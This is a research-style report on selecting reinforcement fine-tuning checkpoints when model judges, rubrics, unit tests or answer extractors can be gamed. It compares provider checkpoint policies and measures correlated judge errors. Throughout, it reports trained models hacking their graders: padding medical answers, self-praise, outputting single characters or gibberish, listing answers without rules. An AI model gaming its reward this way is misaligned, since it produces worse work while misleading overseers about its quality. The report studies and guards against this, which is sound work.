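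The 78.4% deserves some caution because the judges without the rubric were told to pay special attention to false claims and to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Those criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer that training produced. The same comparison was much closer on HealthBench questions. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of them, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. No doctors took part in either comparison.

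The overall rating still fell less with the stronger grader. In the medical runs, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no second grader. They call it the *self-internalization gap*, or self-gap, and it works as follows. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, so that the model can see what the grader will look for, and sample 10 answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in the instructions and once with only the question:

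self-gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the tokens of an answer average −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the difference is −0.3. The self-gap is normally negative because the model could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. It rises towards zero as the model learns to write such answers from the question alone. The suggested stopping point is the checkpoint with the self-gap closest to zero.

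In all four main runs, the checkpoint selected by self-gap was within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, it matched the peak exactly for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models and came 75 steps early for the 32-billion one. Selecting by self-gap lost at most 0.13% in panel reward across the three sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for the training score. The self-gap and the panel score also correlated at 0.91 or higher within each run, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since any two curves that climb early and then level off will correlate strongly.

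The method would fail if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the self-gap could then close without any improvement. The researchers checked this in both GPT-4o-mini runs, and the panel's scores for those answers stayed high throughout. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when given the rubric, about twice what any checkpoint in that run scored without it.

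To calculate the self-gap, a customer has to give each checkpoint an existing answer, under a different prompt from the one that produced it, and get back the probability of every token in the answer. Anyone who has the weights can do this. A hosted service that returns log-probabilities only for text the model is generating provides only half of what the calculation requires. Each test question also needs a rubric.

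The self-gap also misses whatever the rubric omits. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving until the final checkpoint, which the judges without the rubric rated below the untrained model. So the self-gap can replace a more accurate grader of the same rubric, but not a gold signal that measures something the rubric leaves out.

### A judge with a known bias

The true size of the error is unknown with natural graders, but Wang and colleagues could measure it exactly because they added known biases to an ordinary judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, the training score is the ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 if a second judge finds the favoured feature. The ordinary judge's score is the gold score, so the proxy-gold gap at any step is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature. For example, if the feature is self-praise and 60% of answers contain it, the gap is 0.30.

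They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Six runs reached that point, and they also tested the models from those runs on outside benchmarks. IFBench measures instruction following, and Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, uses a language model to compare pairs of answers.

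| Training data and bias | Hacking begins | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructions (IFBench)* | | | |
| Untrained model | – | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| No added bias | – | **33.3** | 8.5 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | **10.5** |
| *Health questions (HealthBench)* | | | |
| Untrained model | – | 42.8 | 10.3 |
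| No added bias | – | **47.4** | 10.6 |
| Phrases of blessing | Step 68 | 43.2 | **10.7** |
| Certain words | Step 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The starting steps depend on the threshold used. For the fixed format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. Of the two runs without hacking, one combined blessings with instructions and the other combined the fixed format with health questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced those features too rarely to find the bonus before training ended, so a longer run might have changed the result.

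Self-praise took longest to appear on both datasets and did the most damage. Had those two runs stopped at step 400, selecting by training score would have carried little risk. By the end, both models were worse than the untrained model, by 8.0 points on IFBench and 6.7 on HealthBench. The training score kept rising after the hacking began, so a customer selecting by it would probably have deployed a late checkpoint and lost at least that much. The study did not publish benchmark scores for intermediate checkpoints, so the full loss from selecting this way could be larger.

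Arena-Hard scores barely reflected some of these losses. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction data had the lowest IFBench score and the highest Arena-Hard score of its group. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's evaluator may favor the same features that the biased judge rewarded. Another possible reason is that Arena-Hard mostly measures something other than instruction following. In either case, a customer using Arena-Hard as the gold signal would have picked the worst of the three biased models.

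An AI agent that read the answers in order did better. The researchers gave it the training logs, including the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but no information about the added bias. It found the start of hacking in all six runs, within 16 steps in five of them. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six. Finding the start of hacking shows a customer which part of the run to examine, though it does not identify the best checkpoint.

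The bonus was artificial and large, and few real judges would add half a point for self-praise alone. But the biases took hold in the same order when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0.

### Exact answers and unit tests

Customers who grade code or mathematics can often use a program instead of a judge. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes many such runs and distinguishes two outcomes. In a *plateau*, the true score stalls while the training score rises, so the customer has wasted some training but loses little by taking the last checkpoint. In a *divergence*, the true score falls, so the last checkpoint is worse than an earlier one.

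Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, observed a plateau when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on logic puzzles about trains. The model read descriptions of several trains and had to find the rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The training grader applied the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checked the resulting labels, so it also accepted a list of the eastbound trains without a rule.

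For the gold score, the researchers renamed every train and car and reran the check, which a real rule still passes but a list of the old names fails. The two scores rose together until about step 250. The training score then kept climbing while the gold score levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. This gap is one of the widest in these experiments, but the selection loss was small because the gold score did not fall. In a second run, the researchers used the renamed puzzles for the reward, and the gap stayed near zero.

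Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed training and gold scores diverging in mathematics. Every problem had an exact answer, but the grader that failed was a model. The usual rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers because of differences in form, so the researchers used a small language model to recheck rejected answers. With an off-the-shelf model in this role, the best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone.

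They then fine-tuned that small model to make it a more accurate checker, and used it to reward the model they were training. The reward jumped around step 450, but scores from GPT-4o, which graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, did not rise with it and dropped steeply towards the end. The trained model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{", or with long stretches of gibberish. The run's best checkpoint still scored 55.6%, so a customer who had saved it would have had a usable model, but the last checkpoint came after the collapse. With the rule-based checker, or with the checker that had not been fine-tuned, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores.

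Leaky unit tests produced a gap between training and gold scores that had almost no consequences. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 small Python tasks. The reward in one arm came from the original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass, and in the other from roughly a hundred additional tests per task. Each arm had five runs with different random seeds, and Zhang preregistered the main comparison.

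The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, with the additional tests as the gold signal, the two arms ended only 0.20 points apart, and Zhang's upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, and the rest failed the additional tests for reasons other than a clear bug. The rate of undeserved rewards was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and had not grown after 800. Because the error stayed constant, the training score could have been used to select checkpoints despite being 8 points too high.

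This experiment is the most carefully designed and the one that found no harm. But it covers short tasks and very small models, and a more capable model may find ways to pass weak tests that these models never tried. Gupta and Joshi also list much worse outcomes, including a small model that fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on a set of school mathematics problems when trained against a grader of individual reasoning steps.

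### Changing the answer extractor

A grader that compares numbers must first find the model's answer in the text. A small experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, shows how much this step matters. The experimenter trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured its accuracy with three extractors. The strict one accepted only a number inside answer tags, the second took the last number in the text, and the lenient one gave credit if the correct number appeared anywhere.

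In one run, the measured improvement depended heavily on the answer extractor. Accuracy rose from 10% to 27% over 100 steps under the strict extractor, which the run used for its reward, while the share of answers with the required tags rose from 42% to 89%. Accuracy rose only from 26.5% to 28.2% when the last number in the text was scored as the answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 50 test answers, the trained model got 24 right and the untrained model got 23.

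Two other runs allow a direct calculation of selection loss. The gold measure here is accuracy based on the last number in each answer, which agreed best with Claude's reading of the answers. In the run that rewarded only the tags, the tag score reached 100% while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, so choosing the last checkpoint over the untrained model would have lost about 20 percentage points. In the run that rewarded answers using the lenient extractor, both measures were highest at the last checkpoint, so the selection loss was zero even though the extractor overstated accuracy by 12 points at the start and 16 at the end.

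Each setting had only one run, and the test with Claude used the model's most likely answers while the other measurements used random samples. Differences of one or two answers are therefore not meaningful. The collapse in the tags-only run and the rise in tagged answers that produced the apparent improvement are both far too large to be noise.

### The runs side by side

The scales differ from row to row, so the losses are comparable only within a benchmark. "At least" marks losses measured against the untrained model because scores for the intermediate checkpoints are missing.

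| Run | Training grader | Gold signal | Gap | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | Exploitation rate 39% → 65% | 0.015 |
| Same, medical | GPT-OSS-120B | HealthBench | Exploitation rate 15–21% | 0.003 |
| Same, science | GPT-4o-mini | Three-model panel | Exploitation rate 63% → 75% | 0.005 |
| Same, medical | GPT-OSS-120B | Panel without rubric | Opposite preferences | At least 1.02 of 7 |
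| Wang and colleagues, instructions | Judge with self-praise bonus | IFBench | Up to 0.5 by design | At least 8.0 points |
| Same, health | Judge with self-praise bonus | HealthBench | Up to 0.5 by design | At least 6.7 points |
| Helff and colleagues | Label check | Check after renaming | 3.5 of 10 | Small (plateau) |
| Huang and colleagues | Rules plus fine-tuned checker | GPT-4o | Opens near step 450 | Large, no figure |
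| Zhang | Original unit tests | About 100 extra tests | 8.37 points, constant | Not measured, probably small |
| GSM8K experiment | Answer tags only | Last number in text | Tags 100%, accuracy 2.5% | About 20 points |
| GSM8K experiment | Lenient extractor | Last number in text | 12 → 16 points | 0 |

The width of the gap is a poor predictor of the loss. Helff and colleagues found a very wide gap but little loss, whereas the worst losses came from runs in which the model stopped doing the task and instead produced output that satisfied the grader. With unmodified model judges, the calculated losses are mostly a point or two out of 100, except where the rubric was lopsided.

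These runs trained only small, open-weight models, not proprietary ones such as o4-mini. Gupta and Joshi found the same bias across the wider literature. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

Most settings also had only one run. Mahmoud and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat theirs, so their error bars cover variation from the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs, which can be large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which ten runs differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

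Most of the gold signals are themselves models, and in one surveyed study the trained model eventually learned to fool its gold judge too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts, using about 3,200 expert labels in each subject, but the graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison therefore does not show how accurately the panel grades the long, criteria-filled answers produced late in a run.

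## Getting the checkpoints out of a hosted service

OpenAI keeps only the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. The training grader assigns that reward, so the service has already used that grader to narrow the choice before the customer compares any checkpoints.

The invented questionnaire run shows how the best checkpoint can be lost. After four validation steps, the service has dropped step 50 and kept step 100 in third place. If the job ran for another 50 steps, with the training score reaching 0.93 and the gold score falling to 0.50, the new checkpoint would replace step 100, even though step 100 is the best.

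| Checkpoint | Training score | Gold score | Kept after step 200 | Kept after step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 0.62 | 0.58 | No | No |
| Step 100 | 0.74 | **0.66** | Yes | **No** |
| Step 150 | 0.83 | 0.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Step 200 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Step 250 | **0.93** | 0.50 | – | Yes |

The company can now do no better than step 150, for a selection loss of 0.05, however good its gold signal is.

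Frequent validation makes this worse. If the training score rises throughout, the checkpoints kept are those from the last three validation steps, so the earliest comes two intervals before the end. In a 200-step run, that checkpoint is from step 100 with validation every 50 steps, step 150 with validation every 25, and step 180 with validation every 10. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example from its developer cookbook, validates every 5 steps, which would leave three checkpoints spanning only 10 steps.

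In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini, the training score peaked around step 450, but the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. If a service had kept only steps 350, 400 and 450, the selection loss on HealthBench would have been at least 0.0078, about half the loss from deploying step 450.

Which checkpoints survive can also depend on chance. OpenAI published a log entry from a real job, and its token counts work out to 20 graded validation answers, too few for their average to be a reliable basis for deleting a model.

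### Keeping the other candidates

The most direct remedy is to pause the job at planned steps. When a job is paused, OpenAI's service creates a snapshot of the current model, which the customer can use like any other fine-tuned model once it passes a safety screening. OpenAI suggests testing the snapshot on held-out data and resuming if the results look good. It does not say whether this snapshot counts towards the three, so the company should collect the snapshot's answers to its 300 test questions before resuming the job. Nobody knows in advance when quality will peak, so evenly spaced pauses are a sensible default.

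The company can also re-grade answers that the service has already stored, which doesn't require the model's weights. OpenAI's service saved the prompts, the model's answers and the training grader's marks from each validation step as a separate run in its Evals product. These records included steps whose checkpoints the service later deleted. If the company uses its 300 unseen questions as the validation set (OpenAI allows up to 1,000), each job produces the answers needed for the comparison.

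Re-grading would show that step 100 had the best answers, but it can't recover that checkpoint. The company would have to run the job again and pause at step 100. Each run samples different answers, so the new checkpoint would be a different model, and the company should grade it too instead of assuming the old score applies.

A job with three validation steps or fewer loses no checkpoints under OpenAI's rule. If a service lets one job start from another's checkpoint, the customer can split a long run into short ones and keep a model from each. Fireworks AI's *RFT parameters reference* distinguishes snapshots of the weights from full checkpoints, which also include the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that computes each update. A snapshot is enough for comparing and deploying checkpoints, but a job that continues from one restarts the optimizer, which can affect the stability of training.

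### Fewer limits on the judge

A training grader has to mark every sampled answer while the job is running. In OpenAI's log entry, the grader marked about 500 answers in one training step, taking 2.7 seconds on average for each. At 500 answers per step, the 20-step job needed about 10,000 marks. Human experts can't work that fast, and OpenAI's service accepted only automatic graders: string comparisons, text-similarity measures, Python code and OpenAI's own models.

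Microsoft has similar limits. It originally allowed GPT-4o and o3-mini as model graders and added three versions of GPT-4.1 in April 2026. A customer's Python grader has no network access, so it can't send an answer to an outside judge. Microsoft has offered graders that call a remote address, but only in a private preview.

AWS leaves more to the customer. *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes the grader for open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's main service for hosted models, as a function that the customer writes and runs on AWS Lambda. AWS advises customers to minimize calls to external services but doesn't forbid them. A customer could therefore train against another company's judge, but would then need a different signal to choose the checkpoint.

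These limits don't apply to saved answers, which are just text. Comparing four checkpoints on 300 questions takes 1,200 marks, and training does not have to wait for them. The questionnaire company can send the answers to any developer's model or to its own security officer for grading. It can remove the step numbers first to hide which checkpoint produced each answer.

### What the other services save

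Bedrock's open-weight service suits independent selection well because customers can list a job's checkpoints, see the step and validation metrics for each, and call any of them by name. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) presents this as a way to "evaluate, debug, and select the best-performing model". AWS doesn't state a limit on how many checkpoints it keeps and refers customers to OpenAI's documentation for details, so it would be prudent to list the checkpoints while the job is running and collect their answers early. Customers also can't resume a job after cancelling it. AWS documents the checkpoint list for open-weight models but doesn't make clear whether jobs on its own Nova 2 Lite offer the same access.

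Getting a Nova checkpoint takes more work on Amazon SageMaker, AWS's platform for building and training models. According to AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, written while the feature was in beta, the customer downloads an archive after training, opens a manifest file and copies the checkpoint's storage path. The beta did not accept validation data during training, so there were no stored answers to re-grade, and AWS told customers to run separate evaluation jobs. Customers can also use the copied path to start further training, so they can build up a set of candidates from a chain of short jobs. SageMaker also offers RFT for open-weight models, with no hardware for the customer to manage. In 2026, AWS extended that option to models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*).

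On its Foundry platform, Microsoft runs an evaluation at each validation interval and suggests using the results to decide whether to stop a job early. It pauses a job that reaches a spending cap and lets the customer deploy the most recent checkpoint, which may be worse than an earlier one. According to Microsoft, customers can copy checkpointed models to another region or subscription, and deleting the original doesn't affect the copy. They can also start a new job from the copy.

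Since November 2026, Foundry customers have also been able to use Programmed Training, a public preview in which they write the training loop and Microsoft runs the hardware (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Writing the loop should let them decide when to save the model, but it takes considerably more engineering.

Fireworks AI supports training code that customers can configure. It doesn't save periodic full checkpoints by default, but one setting turns them on at an interval the customer chooses. Weight snapshots may exist without that setting, but a customer who plans to compare checkpoints should set the interval before the job starts.

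| Service | What it saves during training | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The top three by validation reward, plus a snapshot at each pause | Call checkpoints by name |
| Microsoft Foundry | Checkpoints, with an evaluation run at each interval | Deploy, copy or train further |
| Bedrock, open-weight models | Intermediate checkpoints, with no stated limit | List by step and call by name |
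| SageMaker, Nova (beta) | A checkpoint to collect after training | Deploy or train further |
| Fireworks AI | Weight snapshots; full checkpoints if switched on | Sample answers; resume from full checkpoints |

### Availability in December 2026

OpenAI's RFT service has almost entirely closed. In April 2026, OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead. Because o4-mini was the only model that supported RFT, the October date matters more to RFT customers than the January 6 cutoff for new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's RFT guide still presents o4-mini as available.

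Evals, which stored the answers, became read-only on October 31, and OpenAI scheduled the Evals dashboard and API to shut down on November 30. It directed customers to Promptfoo, a tool for testing models and prompts. A company that exported its answers in time can still identify the best step of an old run and use it to plan a new run elsewhere. It should also keep the original marks, because the version of GPT-4o that judges the questionnaire explanations is due to shut down on January 14, 2027, and after that OpenAI's API can no longer reproduce the training score.

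Microsoft still offers RFT on OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5. Under Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule, the standard o4-mini retired on October 16. Customers who were already fine-tuning it can keep training until at least April 16, 2027, and their deployed models can run until October 16, 2027. GPT-5 RFT moved from private preview to general availability with restricted access in May, according to Microsoft (2026). The standard GPT-5 is due to retire on February 6, 2027, and Microsoft's general policy is to allow training at least until then.

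The same schedule set retirement dates no later than mid-October 2026 for all five model graders that Microsoft had listed. Microsoft runs these graders without the customer deploying them, so the dates may not apply to grading. A customer should confirm that the intended grader still works before building a rubric around it.

### What providers advise

In the guidance described here, OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS do not advise customers to choose a checkpoint with a model grader that was not used in training. The closest is OpenAI's advice to compare model grades with expert ratings, which is meant to detect a hacked grader. The rest of the advice is mostly to read the model's answers.

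OpenAI tells customers to inspect the final step's answers before deployment and compare them with those from earlier steps. It also plots a separate curve for each part of a combined grader. The questionnaire company could use these curves to see whether a rising reward came from the labels or from the judge's marks for explanations. If only the judge's marks rose, the explanations would need closer inspection. Microsoft recommends inspecting answers throughout training to catch problems such as a model that calls a tool nonsensically but still passes the grader's pattern checks.

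AWS's *Evaluate your RFT model* recommends comparing the trained model with the base model on the same varied prompts, which is sound advice. It also recommends ensuring that improvements "align with the reward functions used during training", but a model that has hacked its reward function will easily pass that check.

Fireworks AI suggests watching the KL divergence from the starting model, since a sudden jump may indicate reward hacking. A customer cannot tell from the jump whether the answers got better or worse, but can grade the snapshots on either side of it first.

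In a cookbook example, OpenAI trained o4-mini to answer medical questions with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis, using GPT-4.1 with a scoring rubric as the training grader. Scores sometimes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points because the model padded its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. OpenAI rewrote the grader, testing it on the padded answers, and trained again. Bad checkpoints are therefore worth keeping for testing graders, since their answers contain errors that the untrained model rarely makes.

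OpenAI had another of its models, o3, check the new grader's judgments, while noting that "domain expert review is essential". But it measured the final model mainly with the grader that had trained it. On 100 test questions, the average score over three sets of answers rose from 0.667 to 0.719, which OpenAI interpreted as a sign of stronger medical reasoning.

The final model showed little improvement on a string-based grader from earlier in the project, which had no part in its training. OpenAI considered this unsurprising, because that grader rewards matching words rather than medical meaning. The cookbook also charts scores under the new model grader's name, but individual scores printed from the same data fit the string grader's formula, so the chart appears to be mislabelled. In it, 39 of the trained model's 100 answers fall in the top two of ten score bands, compared with 46 for the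 untrained model. Word matching is too crude to show that the medical answers got worse, but the disagreement between the graders is a good reason to have a doctor read both sets of answers before choosing a model.

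## Choosing a second model grader that does not share the first one's errors

Once the company has saved each checkpoint's answers, it can have almost any model grade them. A second grader helps only if it doesn't repeat the training grader's mistakes. If both graders give undeserved credit for citing an irrelevant section of the security policy, both will prefer the checkpoint that cites irrelevant sections most often, and their agreement will make a bad choice look well supported.

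### What independence means

Two graders are independent if their errors on this model's outputs are uncorrelated among answers of the same true quality. Suppose a security officer rejects 100 of the questionnaire model's explanations. GPT-4o, the training grader, accepts 60 of those 100, and a second grader accepts 30. If the graders are independent, the second accepts about 18 of the 60 that GPT-4o accepted and about 12 of the other 40, which is 30% of each group. If it instead accepts 28 of the 60 and only 2 of the other 40, the two graders tend to accept the same bad explanations.

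The definition keeps true quality fixed because competent graders agree most of the time just by being right. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of independence. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People then labelled 31 runs, most of them chosen to be difficult. The two judges, which come from different companies, had agreed on 23 of these, but the human label differed from their shared verdict in five. The sample is too small and too weighted toward difficult runs to show how accurate the judges are overall.

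Whether two graders share errors depends on which outputs they grade, and training changes the model's outputs. A grader's *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against judges that did not see the reference answers. A Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 27% of a model's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training. For a larger Qwen judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%. Two graders can therefore look accurate and independent on the untrained model's answers but accept the same wrong answers from the last checkpoint.

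### Five ways to differ

A second grader can differ from the first in several ways. The table orders them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What changes | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Errors caused by one wording of the instructions | Weaknesses of the model itself |
| The model, within one family | Errors caused by weak reasoning | Biases common to the family |
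| The model family | Tricks that work on one developer's models | Wrong answers that look plausible to most models |
| The rubric | Faults that the first rubric leaves out | Errors of fact that the judge can't check |
| The evidence | Plausible answers that a reference, tool or test contradicts | Anything the new evidence doesn't cover |

A model usually makes many of the same mistakes however its prompt is worded. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models check product descriptions, each with three quite different prompts. The errors of one model under two prompts had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for models from different families. Rewording the prompt is still easy to try, and Jinyan Su saw no further hacking after switching to a shorter one.

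The next two options are harder to rank. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far the errors a model learns when trained against one judge carry over to other judges. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics questions and judged its own answers without a reference answer. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. Its accuracy stayed near 20%, partly because Zhou had it answer without reasoning step by step. Other judges then graded the same answers.

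| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Discrimination after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the answer | **1.2%** | **1.0%** | **0.96** |

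*Discrimination* is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi's formula multiplies the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints by discrimination to get the difference in their scores. With a discrimination of 0.06, a checkpoint with 10 percentage points more right answers would score only 0.6 points higher.

The larger Qwen judges had somewhat lower false-accept rates than the training judge. Switching to another model family helped with Llama but not with Gemma, which had the highest false-accept rate of all. These rates imply that even Llama would have scored the trained model about 5 points above the untrained one, and Gemma about 12 points above, although accuracy had fallen from 20.9% to 20.2%. A customer who deployed the trained model would have lost little accuracy in this case, but every judge that was given only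 the answers would have scored the model as improved when it was not.

Other experiments also support choosing a grader from a different model family. When Wang gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, they hardly ever fooled it. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it some of the time. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which answers consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, but GPT-4o only 14.6% of the time. Changing family therefore protects well against crude tricks but less well against fluent mistakes.

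The second judge should preferably also come from a different family than the trained model, because a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Zhou cites Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that models verify another family's answers more reliably than their own.

A grader from a different model family can still be a poor grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave undeserved credit on 37% of all medical criteria, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini. A company that replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3-30B-A3B would have a much worse grader, even though it came from a different developer.

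### Changing the rubric or the evidence

Judges that apply the same rubric miss whatever it omits, which is why strong judges could prefer a trained model when given the rubric and reject it when not. They may also misread the rubric in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models specialised for rubric decisions. Even with high reasoning effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised models. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric leaves unstated and a tendency to avoid the top level, but its data can't show which are responsible. The questionnaire company could ask its second judge whether a customer would accept the explanation, without listing the criteria used in training.

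Giving the judge different evidence made the largest difference in Zhou's experiments. When told to recompute each answer, the Qwen3-4B judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before using the model's, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the model's answer was visible throughout. The first instruction apparently let the model's answer influence the judge.

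This method depends on a judge that can do the task. In a programming test, writing a solution first helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, since most of its solutions were wrong. The method also works best when there is one correct answer to compare against. Each question in the questionnaire has one correct label, so a judge could read the security policy and choose a label before seeing the model's. Zhou leaves open-ended text, such as the explanations, to future work.

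Tools and tests can catch errors that several judges miss. In one of Wang's examples, a Qwen judge accepted a fluent solution whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, which a calculator would have caught. In Zhou's programming test, two Qwen judges and a Gemma judge all accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Zhou defined a wrong program as one that failed the unit tests, so the tests rejected all of these. Real tests also miss some errors, so they make a good second signal only if the training grader didn't use them.

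### How many votes a panel is worth

A company could also average several judges instead of choosing one. The *effective votes* of a panel are the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

If *r* is 0, every judge counts in full. If *r* is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge. The correlations in *SynthAVE* give these values for three judges:

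- One model with three prompts (*r* = 0.53): 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.53) = 3 / 2.06 ≈ 1.46
- Three models from different families (*r* = 0.34): 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 3 / 1.68 ≈ 1.79

Using three families was also more accurate, at 91.8% against 89.9%. All 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The study reports a correlation of 0.53 within a family, but each family contained only one model, so the errors of two different models from one developer may be less correlated.

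Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely ahead of the best single judge at 71.8%.

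Adding more judges of this kind would not have helped much, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *k* grows, which here is about 2.6. Rewording the prompts changed the number of effective votes by at most 0.03, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than it did in *SynthAVE*. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 votes.

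A later study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), found less correlation among the errors of weaker models and more among those of the strongest. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, chose the better of two responses and were together worth 3.51 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93% on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were together worth 1.41 independent votes.

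These results fit earlier work. Kohli cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 language models and found that, on some benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Hossain and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a gold signal also combined frontier models from three companies. Its tasks were different, but if its errors were as correlated as the newer trio's, it too was worth about 1.4 votes.

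Maximising effective votes would still be a mistake. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the panel from 1.88 effective votes to 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. Correlation between votes can even fall as decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of their examples, choosing those where judges biased by the order of the responses already supported the wrong one. In the altered sets, votes were less correlated and the panel appeared to go from 3.4 to 6.0 effective votes, but its high-confidence decisions became less accurate.

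The formula has a more basic limit for choosing a checkpoint, because it describes how well averaging cancels errors that vary from answer to answer. Averaging does not cancel an error that every judge makes more often as training continues. Zhou's strict panel accepted an answer only if all three families accepted it, yet it accepted 581 of the trained model's roughly 1,052 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted about 497. Correlation made the panel worse, but most of the problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers.

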